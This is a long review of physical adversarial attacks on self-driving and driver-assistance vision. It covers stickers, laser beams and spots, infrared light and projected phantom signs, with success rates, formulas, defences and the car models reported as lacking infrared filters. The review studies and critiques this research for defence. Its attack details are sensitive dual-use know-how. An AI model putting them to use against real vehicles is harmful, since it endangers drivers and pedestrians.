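Wang and colleagues expressed this difference in two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the detector would first find an unaltered sign, v the car's speed, and t the time for which the detector must find a sign before the system stores it. The car covers vt metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) memory intervals. Let f_j be the chance that the attack succeeds in interval j. A hiding attack has to succeed in every interval, so its chance of success over the whole approach is

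f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every interval, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m).

Experiments usually report success rates for fixed distance ranges, such as every 5 metres, which rarely match the memory intervals. If there are n equal ranges, each one contains m/n intervals, and the formulas apply the success rate measured in that range to all of them:

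SysHA = Π_i (f_i)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π_i (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

HA and AA stand for hiding attack and appearing attack, and Π_i means the product over all n ranges. If the two attacks have the same success rate in each range, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA, as long as the approach contains at least one full memory interval. For example, with five intervals and a 50% success rate in each, the hiding attack works in 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%.

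As an example, the table shows how often YOLO v2 missed the sign with and without the 2018 stickers, which were designed to fool it. The figures for the unaltered sign come from the group's 2023 study, which reports the same results for the stickers.

| Distance (metres) | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames missed, with stickers | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
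| Frames missed, unaltered sign | 0% | 0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 100% | 100% |

The mean for the stickered sign is 56.8%, which sounds like a fairly effective attack. At 30 mph, the car covers 13.4 metres per second. If it needs one second to store a sign, each 5-metre range is 5/13.4 = 0.373 of a memory interval, so

SysHA = (0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 × 0.999 × 1)^0.373 ≈ 0.15.

If a car needs one second to store a sign, the stickers would hide the sign for a whole approach about 15% of the time. If half a second is enough, the stickers have to work for twice as many intervals, which squares the probability and lowers it to about 2%. The time the cars actually need is unknown, although the parking test shows that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore average over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and get 6.6%.

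Even the 56.8% mean has little to do with the stickers, since YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it missed the stickered sign slightly less often than the unaltered one. The stickers increased misses only within 10 metres, where a car travelling at 30 mph can no longer stop in time. Leaving out the two farthest ranges lowers the mean to 35%, but SysHA stays at 15% because multiplying by numbers close to 1 changes almost nothing. A detector's short range therefore inflates the mean much more than it inflates SysHA.

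SysHA uses the share of frames in which the sign is hidden as the chance of hiding it for a whole interval. But a one-second interval contains 20 frames or more, and if the attack hides the sign in 90% of them, the car might still detect the sign in the others and store it. The formula also treats the intervals as independent, although the same print and sunlight affect all of them. If an attack tends to work throughout an approach or not at all, SysHA will underestimate how often it succeeds.

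Of the other two attacks, Zhao's hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames on the detector it was designed for and still had a SysHA of 45.1%. This result fits less well with the paper's conclusion that earlier attacks may not be effective once memory is considered. Jia's attack worked in 47.5% of frames but had a SysHA of 5.2%. When Wang and colleagues tried all three attacks on six other detectors, the average success rate was 39.1% by frames and 12.6% by SysHA.

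Memory instead helps appearing attacks succeed. Zhao's false stop sign worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack from the same paper, but its SysAA was 87.6% on the original detector and 64.2% on the other six. Memory also makes some refinements less useful. Adding Zhao's nested design to a poster made with the 2018 method raised its success rate from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

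Ma and colleagues tested their appearing attack, DiffSign, on two production cars, using a false 5 km/h limit and, on one car, a false "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each poster ten times, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. This is what the formulas predict, but DiffSign is also newer and transfers better between academic models, so the result doesn't show how much memory contributed.

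### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason why hiding attacks did so badly on the four cars. Their evidence is that the SysHA of 12.6% on academic detectors is similar to the 6.67% they measured on the cars. The results for the individual cars don't fit this explanation very well.

| Car | Keeps signs in memory | Stop-sign attacks that worked | Speed-limit attacks that worked |
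|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | not supported |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | not supported | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | not supported | 0 of 6 |

Spatial memory can't be the only reason the attacks failed, because C1 doesn't have it and still resisted every attack. The only car that any attack fooled, C2, does have it, which is the reverse of what one would expect if memory were the main protection. Only two of the cars recognise stop signs, though, so this isn't strong evidence against memory playing some part. The simplest explanation for C1's resistance is that the patterns didn't transfer to its detector. C2 resisted every attack on its speed limit recognition, and Wang and colleagues speculate that manufacturers may tune accuracy separately for different signs. Stored maps can't explain the failed attacks either, because no map would include a sign that the researchers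 had just put up on a roof.

The low speed also makes the failures difficult to interpret. Over 50 metres, a car has about 22 one-second intervals in which to store the sign at 5 mph, but fewer than four at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack that succeeds in 80% of intervals would work in less than 1% of approaches at 5 mph but in more than 40% at 30 mph. Some attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work at normal speeds, at least on cars with spatial memory. The two successes against C2 are also more impressive than they look, since the sign must have stayed hidden for almost the entire approach. The similarity between 12.6% and 6.67% is probably a coincidence, because the first figure assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph and would be far lower at 5 mph.

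Three runs per combination are also very few. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues argue that individual combinations don't need significance tests because all three runs gave the same result. Three matching results are too few to justify that, although they are right that each run gave the car many chances to detect the sign. They could not do many more runs without the light changing, which strongly affects printed patterns. All the tests took place in bright sun, so they provide no evidence about rain or darkness. They also cover only driver assistance, judged by what appears on the dashboard, so they are limited evidence of what a driverless system would do.

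### From a missed sign to a missed stop

The main source of evidence on whether a missed sign leads to a traffic violation is the 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues. In its main test, none of the older attacks made the car run the stop sign, because the tracker had always found the sign before the car reached its braking distance. With Zhao's pattern on the sign, for example, YOLO v3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to brake.

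The simulation may have slightly overstated the car's performance, because it spread the missed detections at random. On a real road, misses probably come in runs, for example while the sun is glinting off the sign, and a tracker drops an object after a long run of misses.

They traced the failure of the older attacks to two design choices. One is the sizes of sign on which researchers optimise their patterns. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with width

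s = Lf/D,

where f is here the focal length of the camera. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s². The sign is small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. At 30 metres it is a third as wide as at 10 metres, and the camera records nine times as many frames for each pixel of growth. The older attacks gave all sizes equal weight, so they put too much effort into close views.

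They also ignored braking. Wang and colleagues limited the optimisation to distances at which the detector can find the sign and the car can still stop. Together, the two changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. Correcting the sizes alone raised it by about 20 points on average, and limiting the range alone by about 28.

The redesigned version of Jia's attack, used on YOLO v5, made the car run the stop sign in 10% of drives at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. It succeeded more often at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where this attack is most effective. With harder braking, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of drives at 35 mph.

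Wang and colleagues also simulated an older attack in which a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with a pattern designed to hide people from detectors. The pattern as originally published caused collisions in an average of about 47% of drives, and the redesigned version in about 82%. The finding that older stop-sign attacks rarely matter therefore does not necessarily extend to attacks that hide people.

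SysHA and the simulation can give opposite results for the same attack. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 never hid the sign between 5 and 10 metres, so its SysHA for the whole approach is zero. Yet it made the simulated car run the sign in 80% of drives at 30 mph, because a car that detects the sign 8 metres away cannot stop in time. SysHA estimates whether the sign will appear on the dashboard before the car passes it. To estimate whether the car will stop, the formula would have to leave out the distances at which it is too late to brake. The simulation accounts for braking distance but not spatial memory, because its car had only an ordinary tracker. A car with such memory would retain a sign that it had detected briefly from 40 metres away, even if the attack hid it from then on.

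The timing of a detection also matters for false signs. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, Zhao's poster never caused an emergency stop because the car only detected it at short range. In a separate outdoor test, YOLO v3 began to detect that poster at about 15 metres but detected DiffSign from 30 metres. Both count as successes under SysAA, even though only one gave the car time to react.

Other parts of the driving software can also correct a network's mistake, so an attack that fools the network may have no effect on the car. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed printed patches in the scenery of a driving simulator and tested them on three complete driving programs from a public competition. The attacker knew everything about the network that processed the camera images but nothing about the rest of the software.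 Patches designed to make the car stop often worked on more than one program. Steering a car out of its lane was harder, because the patch had to fool the network and also overcome the steering controller and, in two of the programs, a rule based on GPS. Under that rule, the software ignores the network's chosen path if it points too far away from the next point on the route, and steers towards the route instead. No real vehicle is known to use these programs.

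### Stop signs on a map

Waymo maps an area in detail, including its stop signs, before its driverless cars start operating there. Waymo says the maps show the car what the road ahead looks like (2020) and that having the permanent features mapped lets the sensors and software focus on moving objects such as pedestrians (2016).

A map of this kind works like a spatial memory that other cars filled on earlier days. If a stop sign is already on the map, the car has a record of it before setting off, even if someone has since put stickers on the sign. The attacker would also have to interfere with the map, or hide the sign from the cars that do the mapping. Hiding attacks on permanent signs are therefore much less worrying for a driverless car with a good map than for a driver-assistance system that relies on its camera.

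A car needs a rule for when its map and camera disagree. If it stops whenever either one indicates a stop sign, a false sign will still make it brake. If it obeys only the signs on its map, it will ignore a real sign that a road crew put up that morning. For stop signs, it is probably better to obey either source and accept some unnecessary stops, although a sudden stop in fast traffic can also be dangerous. For speed limits, the car can use the map to reject implausible readings, such as 85 mph on a street mapped at 35.

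Waymo's cars automatically report differences between the road and the map to its mapping team, so that the map can be updated when roads change. The mapping company HERE explains in *How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions* that it gives little weight to a discrepancy reported by one car, but investigates when several cars report the same one. In one case, a construction crew had added a second sign below an existing one to divert lorries, and HERE updated its map in under 24 hours. Requiring several reports filters out random errors, but it would be less effective against a poster that fools a particular detector, because every car with that detector could make the same mistake at the same spot. HERE would then have to catch the error during its investigation.

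A US school bus extends a stop arm and flashes red lights wherever it picks up children, so a driverless car can't rely on a map and has to recognise the signal on the spot. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026. It is examining whether a software fix from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing school buses, as most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

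These incidents did not involve adversarial attacks, and perception was not always the only problem. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that had stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

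## A laser beam on a sign at night

An attacker using printed patterns has to put stickers on a sign or a poster beside the road, where anyone can find them. Several printed patterns also worked less well after dark. With a laser, an attacker can light up a sign from a distance and leave nothing behind, and the beam shows up best at night. *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing the beam's colour and position so that an image classifier gives the wrong label. In the paper's opening example, a network labels a street sign as a soap dispenser when a beam crosses it.

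### Modelling the beam

Duan and colleagues describe a beam by its wavelength, which sets the colour, and by its position, width and intensity. In the image the beam is a straight line at angle r, so a pixel with coordinates (u, v) lies on it if

v = tan(r)·u + b,

where b shifts the line up or down. The distance of any other pixel from the line is

d = |tan(r)·u − v + b| / √(1 + tan²(r)).

Pixels within half a beam width of the line receive the laser's full colour. Farther out the colour fades, and it stops at five beam widths, so the line has a soft glow on both sides. The program adds this layer of light, l, to the photograph x,

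x′ = x + l,

and cuts off any value above the maximum for a pixel. Intensity doesn't appear in the formula for l, and Duan and colleagues left its effect for later work.

An attacker using a laser beam has only a handful of settings to choose, compared with thousands of individually adjustable pixels in a sticker pattern. This makes the search much simpler but limits the attacker to drawing a coloured line.

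The sum is a rough model of real light. It ignores the surface the beam falls on, although a red sign reflects red light much better than green light. The simulated line also crosses the whole picture, including the background. The classifier in these tests labels the picture as a whole, so light that misses the object can still change the label.

### Searching with confidence scores

The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to submit images and read the network's confidence scores. The attacker looks for the beam that minimizes f_y(x′), the network's confidence in the correct label y for the image x′ that includes the beam.

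The search starts from a random beam. At each step, the program changes one setting slightly, such as the angle of the line, and submits the new image. It keeps the change if confidence in the correct label has fallen. The search stops when another label has the highest confidence or the program reaches its step limit.

A greedy search like this can get stuck at a beam that no small change improves, even when a very different beam would work. So the program starts again from a new random beam, up to 200 times. The attack fooled the network on 72.8% of images with one start, 89.6% with 50 starts, and 95.1% with 200.

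Nobody can aim a real laser exactly as the computer specifies, so for the physical tests Duan and colleagues ran the search on randomly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph. This gave them a range of workable beams. The search relies on confidence scores, which a production car doesn't show outsiders, so attacking such a car would require a transfer attack.

### Results on photographs and on a real sign

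In every test, Duan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which include animals, household objects and vehicles. For the digital test, they added simulated beams to 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. They counted any wrong label as a success, and the attack succeeded on 95.1% of the images, after an average of 834 queries per image.

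For the indoor test, the researchers shone handheld laser pointers of three colours on a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background, and photographed them with a phone. The attack worked every time, and the network's top predictions were mostly the same as in the simulation. The researchers chose a black background because a network can mislabel a cluttered scene even without a laser, and that error would have counted as a success for an attack that only needs a wrong label.

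In the outdoor test, the laser attack on a stop sign succeeded in 77.43% of cases. Duan and colleagues do not report how many photographs they took or how often the network mislabelled the same sign without the beam.

A bigger problem is the choice of network. ImageNet has one category for street signs and none for stop signs, so this classifier couldn't have distinguished a stop sign from a speed limit sign even in perfect light. We also can't infer from its mistakes what a network trained on traffic signs would do, since that network wouldn't have a category for soap dispensers. The test didn't include a detector, a driving system or a moving car. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is still limited in dynamic environments, and they list object detection as future work.

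They also argue that a beam can strike "in a blink", just before the camera takes its picture, and that failing to recognise a stop sign even briefly can cause a fatal accident. Such an accident is unlikely in a car with a tracker like the one described earlier, because the tracker would ignore a flash lasting one or two frames. To hide the sign from that car, an attacker would have to keep the beam on it for much of the approach, which would give people nearby more time to notice.

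### How much the search adds

Duan and colleagues also tested beams without any search, adding the same line to every image. Between 34% and 59% of the images received a wrong label, depending on the line's colour. When they varied the width, the share was 31% for a line one pixel wide and 48% for the widest, which covered up to a tenth of the image.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the fixed beams. The images in the colour test were "randomly collected", and the paper doesn't say that the network had classified them correctly beforehand. ResNet-50 gets about 22% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong. If the figures include such errors, the fixed beams raised the error rate by roughly 12 to 37 percentage points, depending on colour.

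That is still a lot for a line that wasn't tuned to the image, and it suggests that the classifier handles bright streaks poorly in general. Reflections and lens flare could cause similar errors without an attacker.

The search clearly helps, but some of its success may come from making many attempts. Each restart begins with a new random beam, and the paper doesn't compare the search with trying several hundred random beams without greedy steps. Some images must be much more resistant than others, because the search needed up to 200 starts to reach 95% success. If every beam had an independent 40% chance of fooling the network, ten random beams would succeed on more than 99% of images.

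### Two kinds of error

Duan and colleagues sorted the errors into two rough categories. In the first, the beam's colour combines with the object's features and makes it resemble something else. With a yellow beam, the network labelled a king snake as corn, whose kernels look a little like the snake's scales. It labelled a loggerhead turtle as a jellyfish under a blue beam, and a radio as a space heater under a red one.

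In the second case, the beam itself resembles objects of another category. The team added beams to ImageNet photographs and recorded which labels became more common. Green beams raised the share of images labelled "tennis ball" from 0.10% to 2.46%, and red beams raised the share labelled "volcano" from 0.11% to 2.14%. "Spotlight" and "candle" also appeared much more often among the network's top five labels. A map of the image areas that influenced the label showed that the network relied on the beam even when it crossed only a corner of the picture.

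In each colour range, the largest increase in any label's share of the network's first choices was only about two percentage points. Most of the errors must therefore have been spread over many labels, so an attacker would find it hard to choose which wrong label the network gives.

### Training with simulated beams

As a defence, Duan and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with randomly placed beams on about half of the training images. They thought full adversarial training would take too much computation, because it would have meant searching for the worst beam for each image at every step.

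| | Original network | Trained with random beams |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (by image) | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| Average queries per image | 834 | 2,576 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 78.19% | 78.40% |

The retrained network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but the difference could easily be chance, since it comes from one training run. The defence takes few resources and seems worth having, but an attacker who can query the network still succeeds on more than three images in four. The threefold increase in queries would not stop someone running a copy of the network on their own computer.

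The paper doesn't report how the retrained network handles the fixed beams, although training on random beams should help most against them. That result would matter more than the 77.2% for a car that meets far more stray reflections than attackers.

### Why darkness helps

Let E be the ordinary light falling on a sign and B the light that the laser adds. Where the beam falls, the sign becomes brighter by a factor of

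(E + B) / E = 1 + B/E.

Suppose, for example, that B is 1,000 lux. On a street lit at 10 lux, the beam makes that part of the sign 101 times as bright. In sunshine at 50,000 lux, the same beam makes it only 2% brighter, which a camera would barely register. Cameras increase this difference by using longer exposures at night, which amplify the beam along with everything else. In daylight, a white area may already be close to the maximum pixel value, so extra light can hardly change it.

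A car's headlights, however, light the sign ahead, and its surface reflects their light back towards the driver. E rises as the car gets closer.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) measured the effect of ambient light on a related attack, which uses fluorescent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. In dashcam footage from a closed road, the share of frames in which the ink hid the sign from YOLO v3 fell from 91.6% to 31.5% as the light rose from 200 to 3,000 lux, still far below full daylight. Against a ResNet-50 classifier, the success rate fell only from 100% to 84.1%. If laser beams behave similarly, tests on classifiers will greatly understate how much laser attacks on detectors depend on darkness.

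### Laser spots in daytime

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, replaced the single line with a group of small spots. They say that earlier light-based attacks fail completely in well-lit scenes and that theirs is the first to work in daytime. This is plausible, since a laser concentrated on a small spot can be bright enough to show up in daylight. But they don't report how bright the daylight was, so readers can't tell whether the attack would work in full sun or only in shade.

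Hu and colleagues also changed the search method to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of spot arrangements and scores each one by the network's confidence in the correct label. In each round, the algorithm replaces the worst tenth with copies of the best, mixes settings between arrangements and makes a few random changes.

For the digital test, though, they placed the spots at random. This fooled ResNet-50 on 75.8% of 1,000 ImageNet images after an average of 238 queries, and on 87.7% when all the spots were green. Random placement therefore achieved most of the 95.1% success rate that Duan and colleagues reached with their search, which supports the suspicion that repeated attempts account for much of the success.

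Outdoors, the spots caused a wrong label in 29 of 36 photographs of a stop sign taken from straight ahead (80.56%), 28 of 36 at 30 degrees (77.78%) and 15 of 36 at 45 degrees (41.67%). Hu and colleagues call their attack significantly more robust than the laser beam because its 80.56% is higher than the laser beam's 77.43%, a difference of about one photograph in 36.

They then tested the successful photographs on other networks. All 29 taken from straight ahead fooled AlexNet, DenseNet and ResNet-101, but only six fooled VGG19 and three fooled Inception-v3. The perfect scores are hard to interpret without a count of how each network labelled the plain sign. The results for VGG19 and Inception-v3 show that an attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses can't rely on the spots working.

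The physical attack used ten lasers, each projecting one spot that had to land in the right place on the sign. A single beam also needs accurate placement, and *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) criticises the 2021 attack as susceptible to spatial errors in real use.

### A beam that follows the car

As a car approaches, a beam chosen for one video frame may not work in the next. *Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2024) proposed adjusting the beam continuously. A roadside camera watches the approaching car, and a small network uses the car's position to estimate how the sign looks from the car. A second network then chooses the beam's slope, width and colour. It learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and received a reward whenever the beam fooled a set of surrogate classifiers.

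The new method's main advantage is speed. The 2021 search took an average of 14.1 seconds for a stop sign, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 190 metres. The new method took 0.13 seconds, during which the car travels less than 2 metres.

Sun and colleagues tested it on frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. Unlike the two earlier teams, they attacked classifiers trained on traffic signs, which made no mistakes on the unaltered test images. They also reran the two earlier attacks with the light confined to the sign. The table shows the share of the 100 frames for each sign that Inception-v3 misclassified.

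| Attack | Limit 30 | Limit 60 | Limit 90 | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam (2021) | 7% | 1% | 15% | 6% |
| Laser spots (2022) | 5% | 0% | 17% | 1% |
| Embodied Laser Attack | 60% | 33% | 76% | 40% |

The older attacks did far worse in this comparison than in their own papers. Several things changed at once, including the network, the images and the area that the light could cover, so we can't tell from the table which mattered most. The comparison also favored the new method, because Inception-v3 was one of the surrogates used in its training. On three classifiers that the method hadn't trained against, it still succeeded on 39% to 73% of frames with speed limit signs, but on only 16% to 42% of frames with the stop sign.

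Sun and colleagues also tried random beams on the sign. These caused errors in 10% to 13% of frames showing speed limit signs and in none showing the stop sign. The finding that almost any bright line will confuse a network therefore seems to apply mainly to general classifiers when the beam crosses the whole picture. The choice of beam matters much more for a network trained on traffic signs.

The gap between a 77% and a 40% attack success rate determines whether a car with a tracker is likely to detect the sign in time. Suppose the tracker needs six correct frames in a row, the frames are independent, and every wrong label counts as a miss. At the 77.43% success rate from the 2021 outdoor test, the tracker has about a 1% chance of getting six correct frames in a row within 100 frames, so the car would almost certainly run the sign. At 40%, six in a row would take an average of 51 frames,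 or 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second, and the car would usually detect the sign in time. Real errors cluster in consecutive frames, so these figures are rough.

The classifiers most often mistook an attacked 30 speed-limit sign for a 70 sign, which is more dangerous than mistaking it for a lower limit.

For safety reasons, Sun and colleagues tested their attack on videos rather than on a real vehicle. One person held a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera, and the team then applied the attack to the footage, apparently in software. It succeeded in 44% to 52% of frames in four daytime or mixed settings and in 68% of frames at night. The night result fits the expected effect of darkness, but it comes from a single five-second clip.

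### Detectors, traffic lights and real cars

No published study appears to have shone a visible laser on a real sign in front of a moving car and run an ordinary detector on the video. The closest tests each lack part of this setup. *LaserGuider* (2024) used real laser light on signs and included the detector YOLO v8 among its models, but the attacker had first tampered with the training data so that the models would respond to the laser. The same light might not affect a detector trained on clean data.

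In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024), Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues aimed lasers at a traffic light instead of a sign. In older traffic lights, a mirror behind each bulb scatters incoming laser light, so an unlit lamp appears to be on. The team tested a classifier it had trained and those from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. With a red laser on the unlit red lamp, all three classified a green light as some form of red or stop. Making a red light look green worked less reliably, and in the main comparison only Apollo's classifier made that mistake with visible light.

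These tests took place indoors in dim light with a fixed camera. The one test with a moving camera used infrared light, and the camera moved at 2.6 km/h, slower than walking pace. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that the attack still needs testing outdoors and in brighter light. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) adds that they tested only how a network classifies the state of a traffic light, not whether it detects one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also suggest a simple check for two lamps lit at once, which is unusual and could alert the system.

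Researchers have since largely moved on from laser beams. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a new defence for sign classifiers against simulated natural light, shadows and stickers, but not lasers. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that most light-based attacks have targeted older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. They used software to add an optimised triangle of coloured light to everyday photographs, which reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP from 93–98% to 11–36%. Newer networks are therefore not immune to coloured light, although this test again used general photographs rather than road scenes.

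Another drawback of a visible beam is that people can see it. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) raises this objection to both stickers and visible projections, and uses infrared lasers instead. Unlike visible-beam attacks, infrared attacks on signs have also been road-tested. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports trials in which a car drove past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h.

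## Infrared light, pulsed light and projected images

Many cameras pick up infrared light that people can't see, and a camera can catch a flash that a driver misses. Since 2020, researchers have used these differences to design attacks that are harder to notice than printed patterns or visible laser beams.

### Phantoms on a billboard

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, one in a Tesla Model X and the other the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver. They define a phantom as a flat image that such a system treats as a real object. In one test, a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. In another, a projector cast the image of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked. The Mobileye gave false notifications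 in response to both the billboard and the projector. The January 2020 version of the paper also reports that phantoms can make a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

Few attacks on perception have affected a commercial car so directly. This attack also required no knowledge of the network and no optimisation, since a picture of a stop sign already looks like what the detector has learned to find. Nassi and colleagues argue that phantoms aren't ordinary bugs that a programmer could patch, because nobody had trained these networks to tell a real object from a picture of one.

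Sources differ on how long a phantom must last to fool the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) says 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and 0.125 seconds fooled the Mobileye. The research team's own page gives 0.125 seconds for the Tesla. The two Tesla figures could both be right if the shorter image works only some of the time. At 30 frames a second, 0.42 seconds is about 13 frames and 0.125 seconds is about four. A tracker that requires six frames to confirm an object would reject the shorter phantom and accept the longer one.

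The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla chose a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for an object that only the camera detects.

Their proposed defence, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Once the detector has found an object, four small networks each examine one property of it:

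- **Context:** whether the object is somewhere that such an object belongs.
- **Surface:** whether its texture is right, since a sign projected onto a wall may show the bricks.
- **Light:** whether it reflects light as a real object would.
- **Depth:** whether it has the depth of a real object.

GhostBusters combines the four results into one decision. In the team's tests, it had a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. The January version had no depth check. For a stop sign on a billboard, context and light probably contribute most to the decision, because a real stop sign is flat too.

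### How a camera records invisible light

An image sensor counts the photons that reach each of its light-sensitive cells. It can't measure their wavelength, so each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and the camera works out the colours from the counts. These filters let some near-infrared light through, and the sensor counts it along with the rest. An infrared spot therefore appears in a false colour, usually purple or magenta. Most ordinary cameras block this light with a separate infrared filter, but some carmakers leave the filter out to improve vision at night.

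The attack in *Invisible Reflections* shines an infrared laser on a sign. A camera without an infrared filter records a bright disc, but a person sees nothing unusual. Because the attacker aims at the stationary sign, they don't have to track the camera of a moving car.

To design the spot, the team first photographed signs with and without the laser and subtracted one picture from the other. What remained was a disc with a grain of bright and dark dots, called speckle, which laser light produces when it scatters off a rough surface. The team could photograph only some combinations of size and brightness, and averaging two photographs to fill the gaps would have blurred the speckle away. It used a network made for slow-motion video to generate the missing images. A search program then looked for the spot that minimises

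E_v [ f_y( v( x + s(a, b, D, P) ) ) ],

where s is the simulated spot, a and b are its position on the sign, D is its diameter and P is the laser's power. As before, f_y is the network's confidence in the correct label, averaged over many simulated views v. With only four numbers to choose, the search is easy.

Indoors, with the camera 3 metres from the sign, the best spot succeeded every time against all the classifiers and detectors in the main test. Spots in random positions succeeded in 0% to 20% of trials on a stop sign and 10% to 100% on a speed limit sign, depending on the network. Searching for the best spot therefore helped more on the stop sign, perhaps because the speckle stands out less against red than against white.

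The stop-sign attack was also less reliable in other ways. YOLO v3 missed the sign at 6 metres, the distance for which the team had designed the spot, but found it every time at 4, 5 and 7 metres. Faster R-CNN missed it at all four distances. Stop-sign spots designed on the team's own classifier never fooled two other networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet-50, although the speed-limit spots always did.

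For the moving tests, the team drove a car carrying a camera towards the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. The classifiers misread the stop sign in 80% to 100% of frames and the speed limit sign in at least 99%, by day and by night. The car did not use the camera's images to drive. A car travelling at 30 mph would have to start braking more than 12 metres from the sign, so the videos leave out the part of the approach that matters most at that speed. The daytime light was only 982 lux, and the team expects the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the attacker uses a much more powerful and dangerous laser.

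A single spot gives the attacker little control over which wrong label the network outputs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* instead uses a lamp and a patterned film to light most of the sign with infrared while leaving small squares of it dark. This gives the attacker far more patterns to search through, enough to make a network output a particular wrong label. Like the laser attacks, the search requires the network's confidence scores.

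### Detecting the spot in software

The spot covers a small part of the sign, as a patch would, and *Invisible Reflections* tests a certified patch defence, PatchCleanser, against it. PatchCleanser uses masks as ObjectSeeker does, but for classifiers, and certifies a label if masking doesn't change it. This works for a photograph of a dog, which is still recognisable with a piece missing, but on a 35 mph sign a mask over the left side of the 3 can turn it into an 8, in which case the label changes and can't be certified.

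In a software test, PatchCleanser certified wrong labels for 13% of unattacked images, all of them speed limit signs. It certified wrong labels for 54% of images with the laser spot, but the masks in that test were meant for a patch slightly smaller than the spot, so the guarantee didn't cover the attack. The errors on unattacked images are the more serious problem because they would affect a car every day.

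The team's detector checks for the false colours of infrared light and then for the fine grain of speckle. It caught 96% of attacked images by day and 92% at night, with false alarms on two of 75 normal images by day (2.7%) and five of 75 at night (6.7%). At those rates, a car that passes hundreds of signs a day would reject too many real ones, although requiring the alarm to persist over several frames could reduce these errors. The false colours also depend on the sensor, so each camera model would need its own settings.

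### Which cars have infrared filters

These attacks depend on the camera having no effective infrared filter, and *Invisible Reflections* notes that manufacturers seldom disclose whether a car has one. The clearest case is the Tesla Model 3. According to *WIP*, an early version of the same work published in 2023 by Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the Model 3's front cameras have no filter. *WIP* also describes an older attack that shone infrared light straight into a Model 3's cameras and made its software report a false traffic signal, which an effective filter should have prevented.

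*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* also lists sensing systems by Mobileye and Mercedes as sensitive to near-infrared light. The reasons it gives for leaving out the filter include that the filter adds cost and worsens lane-marking detection and low-light vision. However, *Invisible Reflections* reports removing the filter from one of its two automotive cameras before testing it, so at least some cameras made for cars have the filter.

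This evidence covers only particular models at particular times, and apart from the older attack on the Model 3, it consists of statements by people who study attacks. It gives reason to treat some Model 3s as vulnerable, but doesn't show whether newer Teslas or driverless taxis are.

### A pattern that can be switched on and off

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, replaced the laser with a persistence-of-vision display, a spinning arm that carries infrared LEDs. If the arm turns fast enough, a camera records a glowing disc, much as a long exposure turns a moving torch into a line of light. Advertisers use such displays in visible colours.

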